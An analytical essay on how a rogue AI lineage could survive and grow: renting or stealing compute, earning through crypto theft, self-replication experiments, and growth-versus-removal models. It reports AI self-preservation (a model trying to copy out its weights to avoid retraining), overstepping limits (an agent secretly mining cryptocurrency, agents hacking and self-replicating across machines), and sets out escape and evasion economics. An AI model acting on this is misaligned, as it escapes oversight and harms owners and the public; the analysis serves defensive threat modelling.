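Keeping chips from rogue AI would require the fewest participants when the chips are first sold, because a handful of designers supply almost the whole market. Tracking the chips after that is harder. Nvidia's four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. The other half comes from many smaller buyers, who may resell the chips or rent them out.

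A simple model shows how much of the rental supply would have to be under control. Suppose that a share s of the world's compute belongs to suppliers who do not check their customers, and that a rogue lineage can get a fraction f of it in competition with everyone else. Suppose also that it gets a fraction m of the compute at suppliers who do check, because some checks fail. Its share of the world's compute is then

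s × f + (1 − s) × m

Suppose f is 10% and m is zero, both invented figures. If only the five largest owners checked their customers, s would be 29% and the lineage could get 2.9% of the world's compute. Keeping its share below 1% would require the cooperation of suppliers with 90% of the compute. Keeping it below 0.08%, the size of the hundred largest cells in the earlier comparison, would require suppliers with more than 99%. Denying compute to a hundred cells with one chip each would require suppliers with 99.995%, which no realistic agreement could achieve.

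In this model, a good deal depends on whether Chinese suppliers check their customers. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, so if every supplier outside China checked its customers and none inside did, the lineage could get 1%. This is probably too pessimistic, because the Chinese government has its own reasons to know who is using China's data centres. It could also remove a rogue AI from Chinese machines without having to trust the United States.

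Failed checks could matter as much as suppliers that don't cooperate. If every supplier cooperated but 0.1% of the world's compute still went to a rogue lineage, the lineage would have about 20,000 chips. Once nearly all suppliers cooperate, better checks at the big cloud companies would do more good than persuading the last few small ones to join. Neither measure helps with rogue agents already running on an incumbent's own machines, since they don't need to become customers.

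The model also leaves out the cost of compute. At the illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour, 2.9% of the world's compute would cost a lineage about $10 billion a year. If it had to pay for its chips, lack of money would probably limit its growth long before a shortage of careless suppliers did.

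## What rogue AI could earn or steal

Renting 2.9% of the world's compute would cost $10 billion a year, more than North Korea's hackers stole in 2026, their best year so far. A hundred small cells would cost far less. How large a rogue lineage can get therefore depends a good deal on how much it can earn or steal and how often it has to replace copies that somebody has shut down.

### When a copy pays its way

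Segerie's calculation compared a copy's earnings with its rent. But a rogue copy also has to hide, and the lineage has to replace it when it is gone. Without savings to draw on, a lineage can keep its numbers up only if, on average across its copies,

w + s ≥ r + h + d × c

Here w is a copy's hourly earnings, r is the hourly rent for its chips, and s is the part of that rent it avoids by using stolen machines. h is the hourly cost of hiding, d is the chance of losing the copy in any given hour, and c is the cost of replacing it.

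A small model can run on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. Renting an A100 cost $1–2 an hour when Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used one to test self-copying models in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Suppose a rogue copy pays $1.50 an hour in rent and 20 cents an hour to stay hidden, and replacing it costs $50. Only the rent is close to a real price. If each copy lasts a week, replacement adds 30 cents an hour, so a copy has to earn $2 an hour to cover its costs. If each copy lasts a day, replacement adds $2.08 an hour, and a copy has to earn $3.78 an hour.

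Stealing the chip removes the rent but not the other costs. A copy on a stolen machine that the owner reclaims every day still has to earn $2.28 an hour, more than a copy that lasts a week on a rented machine. So defenders can shrink a lineage by keeping its copies short-lived, even if they don't find all of it.

At Segerie's price of $1 per chip-hour, a trillion-parameter copy had to earn $25 an hour. Air and colleagues put the price of two H100s at $5–8 an hour, or $2.50–4 each, which raises the required earnings to about $63–100 an hour. A copy can work on many jobs at once, which makes this easier to earn because the whole amount does not have to come from one customer.

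### Honest work

There is little public evidence on how much an AI could earn legally without human help. In 2025, Anthropic let an AI run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and the shop did not do particularly well. After adjustments and a second phase, Anthropic found an AI-run business less far-fetched, but still saw a wide gap between a capable shopkeeper and a completely robust one. Newer models would presumably do better, but a rogue AI would not have the support of a friendly host, as the shop did.

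A few agents have held large sums. The best-known example in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) is Terminal of Truths, an agent that received some units of a joke cryptocurrency and promoted it until the holding was worth over $1 million. The gain was on paper and depended on the agent's fame, so a lineage in hiding would find it hard to repeat.

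Other agents have lost money just as quickly. One, Lobstar Wilde, mistakenly sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. Another, AIxbt, sent $100,000 to an attacker who had given it a false command. Losses like these directly reduce w in the survival condition.

Even a competent rogue AI would have trouble covering its costs through honest work, because legitimate operators running similar agents would push prices down towards the cost of the chips. The rogue AI also has to pay for hiding and for replacing lost copies, which in the example above adds 50 cents to a rent of $1.50 even if its copies last a week. It would need a better model than legitimate operators have, free chips, or work that those operators refuse to do.

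### What thieves take in a year

Honest operators refuse some work, most obviously crime. Cryptocurrency theft gives a fairly good idea of the scale of crime, because investigators can see how much has moved on the public ledgers, called blockchains, that record payments. Chainalysis, a company that traces these payments, put the 2025 total at $3.4 billion, as reported in The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*. North Korean groups took at least $2.02 billion of it.

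The 2026 total was much higher because hackers took about $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies it. The blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs puts North Korea's thefts for the year at $7.4 billion, according to iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto* (2026).

*Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026) counts $2.38 billion in losses other than Binance's through October, about 5% less than in the same months of 2025, although the number of attacks rose from 120 to 325. Most attacks bring in little. The median hack in the first half of 2026 took about $219,000, according to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026).

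These totals leave out scams and other fraud, from which North Korea also makes money. They also leave out thefts of ordinary money, which some trackers count. Coin Insider's *PeckShield Reports $268.8M in November Crypto Hack Losses*, for example, includes an attack on the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa that cost it about $133 million.

The people behind the largest thefts had advantages that a rogue AI would lack. North Korea shelters its hackers and gets some of them hired by cryptocurrency companies under false names. Fortune (2025) reports that three hacks accounted for more than two thirds of the money stolen in 2025. A lineage that has to pay rent every week cannot count on a hack that large, although a single success could keep a small lineage going for years.

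In December 2025 Anthropic published a study of how much AI agents could steal on their own from *smart contracts*, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested agents in a simulator on copies of 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Together, ten models found working attacks on 207 of the contracts, worth $550 million.

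That figure is far too high as an estimate of income, because every contract in the set had a known flaw and the models may have read about some of the thefts in training. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. From these contracts, three models together took $4.6 million. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, took $3.7 million, and two flaws accounted for nearly all of the value.

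The most realistic test used 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Two models each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476 to run, which left a profit of $218, or an average of $109 per flaw. The $218 would rent one A100 for four to nine days.

Results have probably improved since, because the simulated takings had been doubling every 1.3 months and each attack was getting cheaper. Xiao and colleagues expected this growth to level off eventually. The amount thieves can take is also limited, because it depends mainly on how much money the contracts hold.

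A rogue AI would also have competitors in crime. Four days after the agents found one of the two new flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer got to the money exposed by the other flaw first and returned it to its owners. Criminals can rent the same frontier models as everyone else, including people who fix contracts before they are robbed. As with honest work, most of the easy money may go to whoever has the best model and the lowest costs.

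The table shows how many H100s some of these sums could rent for a full year at $2.50–4 an hour, if the thief spent everything on chips. It compares those numbers with the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025.

| Income | Amount | H100s for a year | Share of the end-2025 stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| One median cryptocurrency hack | $219,000 | 6–10 | under 0.0001% |
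| Claude Opus 4.5's simulated thefts | $3.7 million | 106–169 | under 0.001% |
| North Korea, 2025 | $2.02 billion | 58,000–92,000 | 0.3–0.5% |
| North Korea, 2026 | $7.4 billion | 211,000–338,000 | 1.1–1.7% |

The last row overstates the thief's share, because the world's stock of chips has grown quickly since the end of 2025. If the stock has doubled, the share is roughly 0.5–0.8%.

The money North Korea stole in 2025 would have paid for the hundred largest rogue cells in the earlier comparison several times over. But 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 would cost $22–35 billion a year, or three to five times what North Korea stole in 2026. Theft on the scale people have managed so far could therefore keep a rogue minority running, but not buy a large share of the world's compute.

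### Paying with cryptocurrency

A rogue AI that stole money would still have to spend it. Marino and Juels explain why cryptocurrency would suit an AI. An agent can hold it without a bank account or an identity document, and nobody can reverse a payment. The ledger is public but lists addresses instead of names, so investigators may not know whether an address belongs to a person or an AI. Legitimate payments are also getting easier for agents. One open payment standard, x402, lets websites charge AI agents in *stablecoins*, cryptocurrencies whose issuers try to keep their price close to that of an ordinary currency such as the dollar.

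Cryptocurrency is easiest to control where it is converted into something else. Exchanges that swap it for dollars can check their customers' identities, and stablecoin issuers can freeze their own coins. Marino and Juels point out that some exchanges and issuers do poor checks, and that criminals still use stablecoins heavily even though issuers can freeze them. The agent can also avoid exchanges by buying compute from a hosting company that accepts cryptocurrency.

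The Binance theft is a useful test of Ngo's claim that it is easier to stop a rogue AI from spending money than from stealing it. Frances reports that, by the security company CertiK's count, $3.03 billion was frozen or returned in October, mostly from Binance. Coin Insider notes that freezing stolen coins does not return them to their owners, but frozen coins are also useless to a thief who needs to spend them.

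This left the thieves with over $3 billion, enough to rent roughly 95,000–152,000 H100s for a year. So Ngo seems about half right in this case, which was unusually favourable for the investigators, who were chasing the largest theft on record. In November, thieves took $268.8 million, according to the security company PeckShield, and Chainalysis helped freeze nearly $10 million. Other companies may have frozen additional funds.

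A rogue AI that stole $3 billion would also have trouble finding anyone to rent it 100,000 chips without asking questions. A lineage that needed only a few hundred chips could rent them much more easily. Seizing and freezing money, like most of the other barriers, therefore works best against a large lineage.

### Machines that somebody else pays for

A rogue AI could steal computing instead of paying for it. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers took an access key for publicly available AI models and used about $600,000 worth of computing on METR's account over three weeks. At $2.50–4 an hour each, that money would have rented 300–480 H100s for the same period.

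METR's staff were slow to notice the misuse, although they evaluate AI models for dangerous abilities and should be better at this than most. They were used to very heavy computing and odd error messages. The developer had also given METR free credits, so there was no bill to alarm anyone and no spending limit on the key. A company that paid for its own use would probably have noticed sooner. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

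The attackers were outsiders, not rogue AI. A rogue agent with the same key could have used frontier models for three weeks, and they would have been far better than the unguarded models that Symantec's decoy imitated. Other thieves want such keys too. In May 2026, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models made heavy use of AI agents to search METR's systems for weaknesses. METR found no sign that they got any private data.

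Criminals also use botnets to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that earn new coins. Mining suits a botnet because the work divides into small pieces that weak machines can do independently. A rogue AI could earn some money this way from machines too weak to run a useful model.

Running a large model on a botnet is much harder. A million household devices, each with 4 GB of memory to spare, would together have as much memory as 50,000 data-centre chips, enough to hold 2,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. But each copy would be spread over 500 devices, and generating each token would require passing data through all of them in turn. If each step across the internet took 30 milliseconds, one token would take 15 seconds, and an answer of a thousand tokens would take over four hours.

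A chain of devices could work on many answers at once, as Wijk's cells would, but home connections limit this too. At his figure of 32 kilobytes per token, a home connection uploading 10 megabits a second could carry about 39 tokens a second, compared with 30,000 for the data-centre connection in his calculation.

Household devices are also unreliable, because people turn them off and home connections drop. If each of the 500 devices worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work less than 1% of the time. Spare devices would help, but each would need its own copy of part of the model, and the swarm would have to keep moving those parts between devices.

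So a million hijacked devices would be more useful running many separate small models, like the one in Zhou and Freeman's household tests. A lineage of such models could meet the survival condition with almost no income, since the devices' owners would pay for the machines and the electricity. But even a million weak models on slow machines would have little chance of doing work that needs a frontier model.

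### Palisade's copying experiment

Air and colleagues published Palisade's test of self-copying agents in May 2026. They gave the agent one instruction, to break into a named machine and install a copy of the model and the software that lets it act as an agent, and then gave it no further help. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

The researchers built the targets to be vulnerable. Each had a single weakness of a common type that was fairly easy to exploit. None had defensive software, and all stored login details where a successful intruder would find them. Each also had chips good enough to run the model.

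| Model running the attack | Runs without a refusal, of all runs | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 of 26 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 of 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 of 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 43 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% |
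| GPT-5 | 47 of 50 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 of 127 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% |

Leaving out the refusals makes sense when estimating how often a rogue AI would succeed, because a rogue AI is assumed to want to copy itself. The resulting rates are a poorer guide to how these models usually behave, since GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs. The samples are also small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, so its true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 22% to 47%.

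The Qwen3.6-27B result is the more worrying of the two highest-profile ones, even though its rate was 33% and Claude Opus 4.6's was 81%. Qwen3.6-27B is small enough to run on one A100, and it copied its own weights. Claude Opus 4.6 could not access its own weights, so it installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. If that copy then attacked another machine, it would have only Qwen's abilities.

Breaking in was often easier than installing the model. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but got a copy working in only 19%. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control every time but got a copy working in only 16%. Air and colleagues attribute most failures late in a run to slow transfers or to agents running out of room for their working notes. Better supporting software might fix both problems, so these copying rates may understate what the same models could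 do.

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make more copies. In one version of the test, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. Each target had a different weakness, so the drop does not necessarily mean later copies were worse.

In another version, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then from there to Finland, and then to India. It exploited a different weakness each time and sent the original instruction along with the model. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. Air and colleagues then stopped the experiment, with the last copy still working.

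This is good evidence that a small open-weight model can carry out the whole copying process when the machines are easy to enter, but much weaker evidence about well-defended machines. The agents also did not have to look for targets, because the researchers had set up each machine to lead to the next. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips would probably be the main obstacle on the real internet, where few publicly reachable servers have such chips.

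The agents did not have to earn anything either. Palisade paid for the machines, and no owner was trying to get them back. For the survival condition, the experiment gives some idea of c, the cost of a replacement, under very favourable conditions, but no estimate of w or d.

### Money, persistence and motive

RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's set of tests, covers some of what Palisade left out. Its tasks include buying compute from a cloud company, passing the identity checks that banks use, copying a model, and keeping the copy running. In the original 2025 tests, according to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries in 15 of 20 task families.

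AISI published newer results that December in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. On 11 of the 20 families, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 or earlier succeeded over 60% of the time. The models were better at obtaining compute and money than at copying themselves onto the compute and keeping access to it. AISI thought the models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing.

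Those scores are now more than a year old, and they predate Claude Opus 4.6, which did much better than its predecessors in Palisade's test. Obtaining money on a test is also much easier than earning a living, because an agent can pass a task by completing one purchase, while a lineage has to pay its costs every week, including the cost of its own mistakes.

The agents in Palisade's experiment were told to copy themselves, so it did not test whether a model would do so unasked. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by the end of 2025. Other researchers have seen models try in particular circumstances. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents about how its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in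 the comparison group.

An AI could also seek resources before it seeks to replicate. Marino and Juels mention an agent in development at the Chinese company Alibaba that secretly began mining cryptocurrency without being told to.

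## Whether a small rogue population can grow faster than it is removed

A rogue lineage that covers its costs can still end up with a smaller share of the world's compute, because states and firms keep buying chips. Whether its share grows depends on how fast its copies set up new copies, how fast owners and defenders remove them, and how fast everyone else's compute grows.

### How a share changes

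Suppose rogue compute grows at a rate r and the rest of the world's compute at a rate g. Both are continuous yearly rates, so compute that doubles every T years grows at a rate of ln 2 / T, where ln is the natural logarithm. If s is the rogue share, then s/(1 − s) is the ratio of rogue compute to everyone else's, known as the *odds*. Over t years, growth multiplies the odds by

e^((r − g)t)

As an illustration, take a rogue share of 1 in 100,000, which would be 200 chips in a world of 20 million. If rogue compute doubles every 3 months and the rest every 9 months, r is about 2.77 and g about 0.92. The odds then rise about sixfold each year, and the lineage catches up with the rest of the world after

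ln(99,999) / (2.77 − 0.92) ≈ 6.2 years

Suppose that rogue copies also disappear at a *removal rate* of 2 a year, through shutdown, detection or lack of money, so that the average copy lasts six months. Rogue growth drops to 0.77, which still more than doubles the number of copies each year. But this is slower than 0.92, so the rogue share falls by about 14% a year. The falling share is more reassuring if serious harm takes a large share of the world's compute than if it takes only a fixed amount.

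The 9-month doubling time matches the current growth in chip sales, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts at 2.5 times a year. The installed stock of chips has been growing faster, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. The table shows how the example changes if the rest of the world grows at different rates.

| Growth of everyone else's compute | Years to parity without removal | Yearly change in rogue share, removal rate of 2 |
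|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | more than doubles |
| Doubles every 9 months | 6.2 | falls 14% |
| Triples every year (the stock in 2025) | 6.9 | falls 28% |
| 3.3 times a year (an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2022 onwards) | 7.3 | falls 34% |

If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the growth of the stock should slow towards the same rate, so 6.2 and 6.9 years are both reasonable answers. But both rates can change. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and it sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant.

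The first row is relevant to Greenblatt's worry that rogue AI would catch up during a slowdown. With a removal rate of 2, the rogue share falls while the incumbents keep building and rises once they stop. But if the lineage starts at 1 in 100,000, the incumbents would have to stop building for about 15 years before it matched them, so a short pause would matter little.

The result is much more sensitive to the rogue growth rate. If rogue compute doubled every 6 months instead of every 3, parity would take 25 years even without removal. If it doubled every month, parity would take about a year and a half. Nobody has measured this rate outside a laboratory. It probably depends mostly on how long a rogue AI takes to find the next suitable machine, or the money to rent it, since Palisade's agents needed less than an hour per copy.

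### When the easy machines run out

The lineage in the example would need about 25 doublings in a row to reach parity. By then it would hold over 6 billion H100-equivalents, about 300 times the total that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. Long before that, it would probably have taken most of the machines that were easy to take.

A simple way to include this is *logistic growth*, in which the growth rate falls as the population N approaches a ceiling K:

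dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

While N is far below K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. Suppose the lineage can reach only 20,000 chips, starts with 200, and would double every 3 months if there were no ceiling. After six months it would have about 780 chips, compared with 800 without the ceiling, so an observer could hardly tell the two cases apart. After three years it would have about 19,500 chips with the ceiling and 819,000 without it.

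Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, followed this kind of curve. It exploited a weakness that Microsoft had just fixed, but a third of all machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) studied the worm's rise and decline in 62 countries. Defenders had taken over the web addresses from which the worm fetched its instructions, so they could log infected machines when they connected.

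In most countries the infections grew quickly, levelled off and then declined slowly. The peak typically came around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the last important fixes, and countries with faster growth tended to peak earlier. Asghari and colleagues conclude that infections probably peaked when the worm ran out of vulnerable machines. At the peak, the median country had about one infected machine online for every thousand broadband subscribers, and the worst-hit countries had about one for every hundred.

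The limit on how many machines a worm can infect can also rise. On 21 November 2008, the internet measurement group CAIDA saw the number of computers scanning for this type of target climb to 114,911 in one hour. Scanning then stayed fairly stable until 29 December, when it rose again at about the time a new version of Conficker appeared. That version could also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords, so it could infect machines that the earlier version couldn't reach.

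Conficker's makers had to write a new version before it could infect a wider range of machines. An AI worm that works out a separate attack for each machine could widen that range itself as it spread. But a rogue copy needs a computer with enough memory to run a model, while Conficker could run on almost any unprotected Windows computer. A rogue lineage might therefore start with far fewer potential hosts than an ordinary worm but be better at adding to them. The speed of its first few doublings would give little indication of how large it would eventually grow.

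### Agents that do better in company

In the argument so far, the number of copies affects the growth rate only through scarcity. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, consider what happens if agents spread better when there are more of them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, used a message board to share what they had found.

Their model counts only active agents that can help add others, so weights sitting on a disk do not count. In the simplest version, each agent works alone. During one attempt period, each agent makes one attempt to add more, which succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ agents on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members in the same period. If τ is the length of the period, the population changes at the rate

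τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

A rogue population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ. For example, if a success adds two agents (κ = 2) and 20% of agents disappear in each period (μ = 0.2), more than 10% of attempts have to succeed. The number of agents doesn't change this threshold, because additions and losses both rise in proportion to it.

In the other version, all N agents work on one attempt together, and a success lets the population add κ agents for each existing member. The threshold is still μ/κ, but the probability of success, p(N), now rises with the size of the group:

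p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate at a tested size N₀, and β is the *collaboration gain*. Crawley and Tanaka derive the formula by treating an attack as a search through branching possibilities. Each step deeper multiplies the work but solves a constant fraction of the cases still unsolved. If agents can divide the search among themselves, each doubling of their number cuts the chance of failure by the same percentage, about 2.4% when β = 0.035.

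Setting p(N) equal to the threshold gives the critical population:

N_crit = N₀ × ((1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the threshold is 20% and the collaboration gain is 0.035. The critical population is then 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463. A group of 400 such agents shrinks until it disappears, while a group of 500 grows.

Ecologists call this a *strong Allee effect*. The population shrinks when it is below a certain size and grows when it is above it, because its members do better when there are more of them. The effect is named after the ecologist Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

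Small changes in the inputs greatly change the critical population. If losses rise by a quarter, the threshold rises from 20% to 25% and the critical population rises from 463 to about 2,900. The table gives other cases, all starting from 16 agents with a 10% success rate. Crawley and Tanaka estimated the lowest and highest gains from OpenAI's published results for its model GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of writing working attacks for known software flaws.

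| Threshold (μ/κ) | Gain of 0.025 | Gain of 0.035 | Gain of 0.069 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 157 | 82 | 37 |
| 20% | 1,780 | 463 | 88 |
| 25% | 23,500 | 2,900 | 225 |
| 30% | 371,000 | 21,000 | 611 |

The estimates of the gain are weak. Each rests on results for 1, 4 and 16 agents, and many curves that fit those three points would diverge at larger sizes. The test also did not involve setting up new agents. On a web-search test the gains were much higher, from 0.113 to 0.328, which would put the critical population at 23 to 45 with a 20% threshold. Setting up copies involves both breaking in and looking for targets, so it is unclear which test is the better guide. The evidence for the general shape of the curve is somewhat better. Crawley and Tanaka cite an experiment with up to 1,024 agents in which success on software tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents.

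If the model is right, it supports both sides of the dispute. A few escaped agents would die out even if a larger group of the same agents could take over a network, which supports the view that a small start keeps rogue AI small. Hiding in separate cells would also weaken the agents, because a thousand of them split into a hundred cells that never communicate would behave like a hundred groups of ten, and every group would shrink. But a developer who tests 16 agents and sees them fail has learned little about what 10,000 would do, and a swarm that starts inside a large AI company could be above the critical size from its first day.

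### Two assumptions that may not hold

Crawley and Tanaka assume that the fraction of agents lost is the same at every population size. Ngo expected it to rise with size, because a large lineage is easier to detect. Suppose a success adds one agent for each member, and losses start at 20% for a group of 16 and rise by 2 percentage points with every doubling. With the gain of 0.035, the probability of success then stays below the fraction lost at every size, so no population is large enough to grow.

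The share of agents removed could also fall as the population grows if defenders are short of staff. Suppose defenders can remove at most 50 agents per period, and the agents, each working alone, increase their number by 10%. A population of 400 gains 40 and loses 50, so it shrinks, while a population of 600 gains 60 and loses 50, so it grows. A shortage of defenders can therefore create a critical population, here 500, even if the agents don't collaborate.

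The model's other doubtful assumption is that machines never become scarce, so a larger group gains more of them from a joint success. This could happen if the agents broke into a large cloud company and each could then start new copies there. But breaking into one hospital's network would give 10,000 agents no more machines than it would give 16.

If each success instead yielded 100 machines however many agents took part, and the loss rate stayed at 20%, the 16 agents would grow to about 73 and stop. At that size their attempts succeed about 15% of the time, which brings in about 15 new agents per period, just enough to replace those they lose. Under this assumption small groups grow and large ones stall, the reverse of the Allee effect. The model's main result therefore depends heavily on what a typical success yields, and Crawley and Tanaka have no data on this.

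If a shared message board or a central coordinator becomes a bottleneck, so that useful work levels off at a few thousand agents, the critical population in the paper's example rises from 463 to about 550. Below a gain of about 0.026, no population can grow. If extra agents get in one another's way, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow.

Crawley and Tanaka say that the model predicts a threshold but does not establish whether current agent populations are near one. They present it as a framework for experiments. It seems most useful for identifying which numbers matter, and ordinary malware offers some evidence about one of them, the loss rate.

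### How fast defenders have removed malware

Takedowns often have a quick effect that soon fades. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examines a global operation against services that charge a fee to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Attacks fell significantly after the first wave of the operation but recovered within about six weeks. That wave took place around Christmas, when attacks tend to fall anyway, so the operation may have caused only part of the drop.

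*Marked for Disruption* (2021) reviews earlier research that similarly found most botnet takedowns had little effect left after six weeks. If the people behind a botnet stay free, they can rebuild it in a form that is harder to take down.

Those studies mostly measure how quickly criminals recover. The makers of the Conficker botnet had abandoned it, so it gives a better idea of how quickly infected machines disappear when nobody is rebuilding the network. Asghari and colleagues found that the number of infected machines in the median country fell by 0.9% a week, or 37% a year. The annual decline ranged from 23% in the slowest countries to just over 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

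A decline of 37% a year corresponds to a removal rate of about 0.47 in the worked example. That is less than a quarter of the rate of 2 that made the rogue share fall, and about a sixth of the 2.77 that would stop the lineage from growing. With removal at Conficker's rate and the rest of the world's compute doubling every 9 months, parity would come after 8.3 years instead of 6.2. The true removal rate was probably a little higher, because any reinfections would have offset some of the removals in the measured decline.

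Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker disappeared faster in countries such as Germany, Australia and Japan, where national centres helped internet providers warn customers and clean their machines. Providers may have thought a botnet without a controller was not worth the expense. Yet 15% of the internet addresses with another serious infection, GameoverZeus, also appeared in the Conficker logs. Neglected machines seem to get infected repeatedly, and a rogue AI could break into them too.

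*MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, describes a botnet that has been even harder to remove. Mozi infects routers, video recorders and similar devices, which pass the malware directly to one another without a central server. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that removed the malware, and many people considered Mozi dead. Nearly two years later, Mohammed and colleagues still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day. An earlier study had found about 17,000 a day in 2022, before the update.

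Nobody appears to be maintaining Mozi, and it still exploits the same old weaknesses. It persists because it infects devices about as fast as it loses them. Its survival is good evidence that even a population with no intelligence can maintain itself on neglected hardware. But it has not grown, and most of its devices could not run a useful model.

Rogue copies on data-centre chips would probably disappear much faster than Conficker did, because owners guard those chips closely, whereas Conficker's victims often noticed nothing. On neglected machines, removal may be as slow as the malware figures suggest, or even slower, because a rogue AI could respond when defenders tried to remove it.

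A rogue lineage could also be harder than a botnet to disable without removing it. Defenders made the Conficker botnet nearly harmless by blocking the web addresses it checked for orders, at first 250 new ones every day. The blocking failed twice in March 2009, and Conficker's makers used the gaps to update part of the botnet to a version that generated 50,000 possible addresses a day, which were much harder to block. Rogue copies that make their own decisions would not need to check for orders, so defenders would have to find the machines they run on.

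### What somebody would have to measure

The most useful missing number is how long a rogue copy would last on different kinds of machine. Cloud companies could measure this without waiting for an escape. They could plant harmless test copies in their own data centres without telling their security staff, and time how long the staff took to find them. Repeating the test with ten copies and then with a thousand would show whether larger populations lose members faster.

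Measuring growth is harder, because a realistic test would require attacking real networks. Researchers can still scan the internet for machines that are vulnerable and powerful enough to run a model, which would give a rough upper limit on how far a rogue population could spread. They would have to repeat the scan often, since smaller models keep getting better and owners keep fixing weaknesses.

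To test the effect of group size, Crawley and Tanaka propose *ecological red teaming*, in which developers let progressively larger groups of agents try to spread inside a closed environment. They also want developers to deploy no more agents than these tests have covered, and to repeat the tests for every new generation of models. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cyber tasks cover at most 16 agents.

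The tests should also record how many new machines each success yields and whether that number rises with the size of the swarm. If it does, a large swarm could grow where a small one would die out. If it stays fixed, adding agents would mostly increase the number that the swarm has to replace.

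## How far rogue lineages fall behind the frontier

A lineage that replaces every copy it loses will still fall behind if its weights stay the same while the best models improve. A lineage's *capability lag* is how far its best model trails the frontier, measured in time. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year on this index since September 2024, so a lineage that never changed its model would fall behind at that rate.

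A rogue lineage could eliminate its lag by training its own frontier model, but hardly any could pay for this. Lineages have four cheaper ways to reduce the lag: downloading newly released open-weight models, training a model on a stronger model's answers, waiting for training to become cheaper, and spreading training across scattered machines.

### What a frontier model costs to train

Companies rarely publish what they spend on training, but Epoch AI estimates how much computation was used to train some models. The table shows three models with similar ECI scores. The rent is based on the earlier illustrative figures of $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The last column shows how long the hundred largest rogue cells in the earlier comparison would need to train each model if all 16,000 of their chips could work together on nothing else.

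| Model | Release | ECI score | Training operations | Rent | Time on 16,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | 10 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $92 million | 4 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $690 million | 2.5 years |

Epoch AI labels the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The rent also leaves out staff, data, experiments and failed runs. Newer models may well have cost more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record score of 174 in November.

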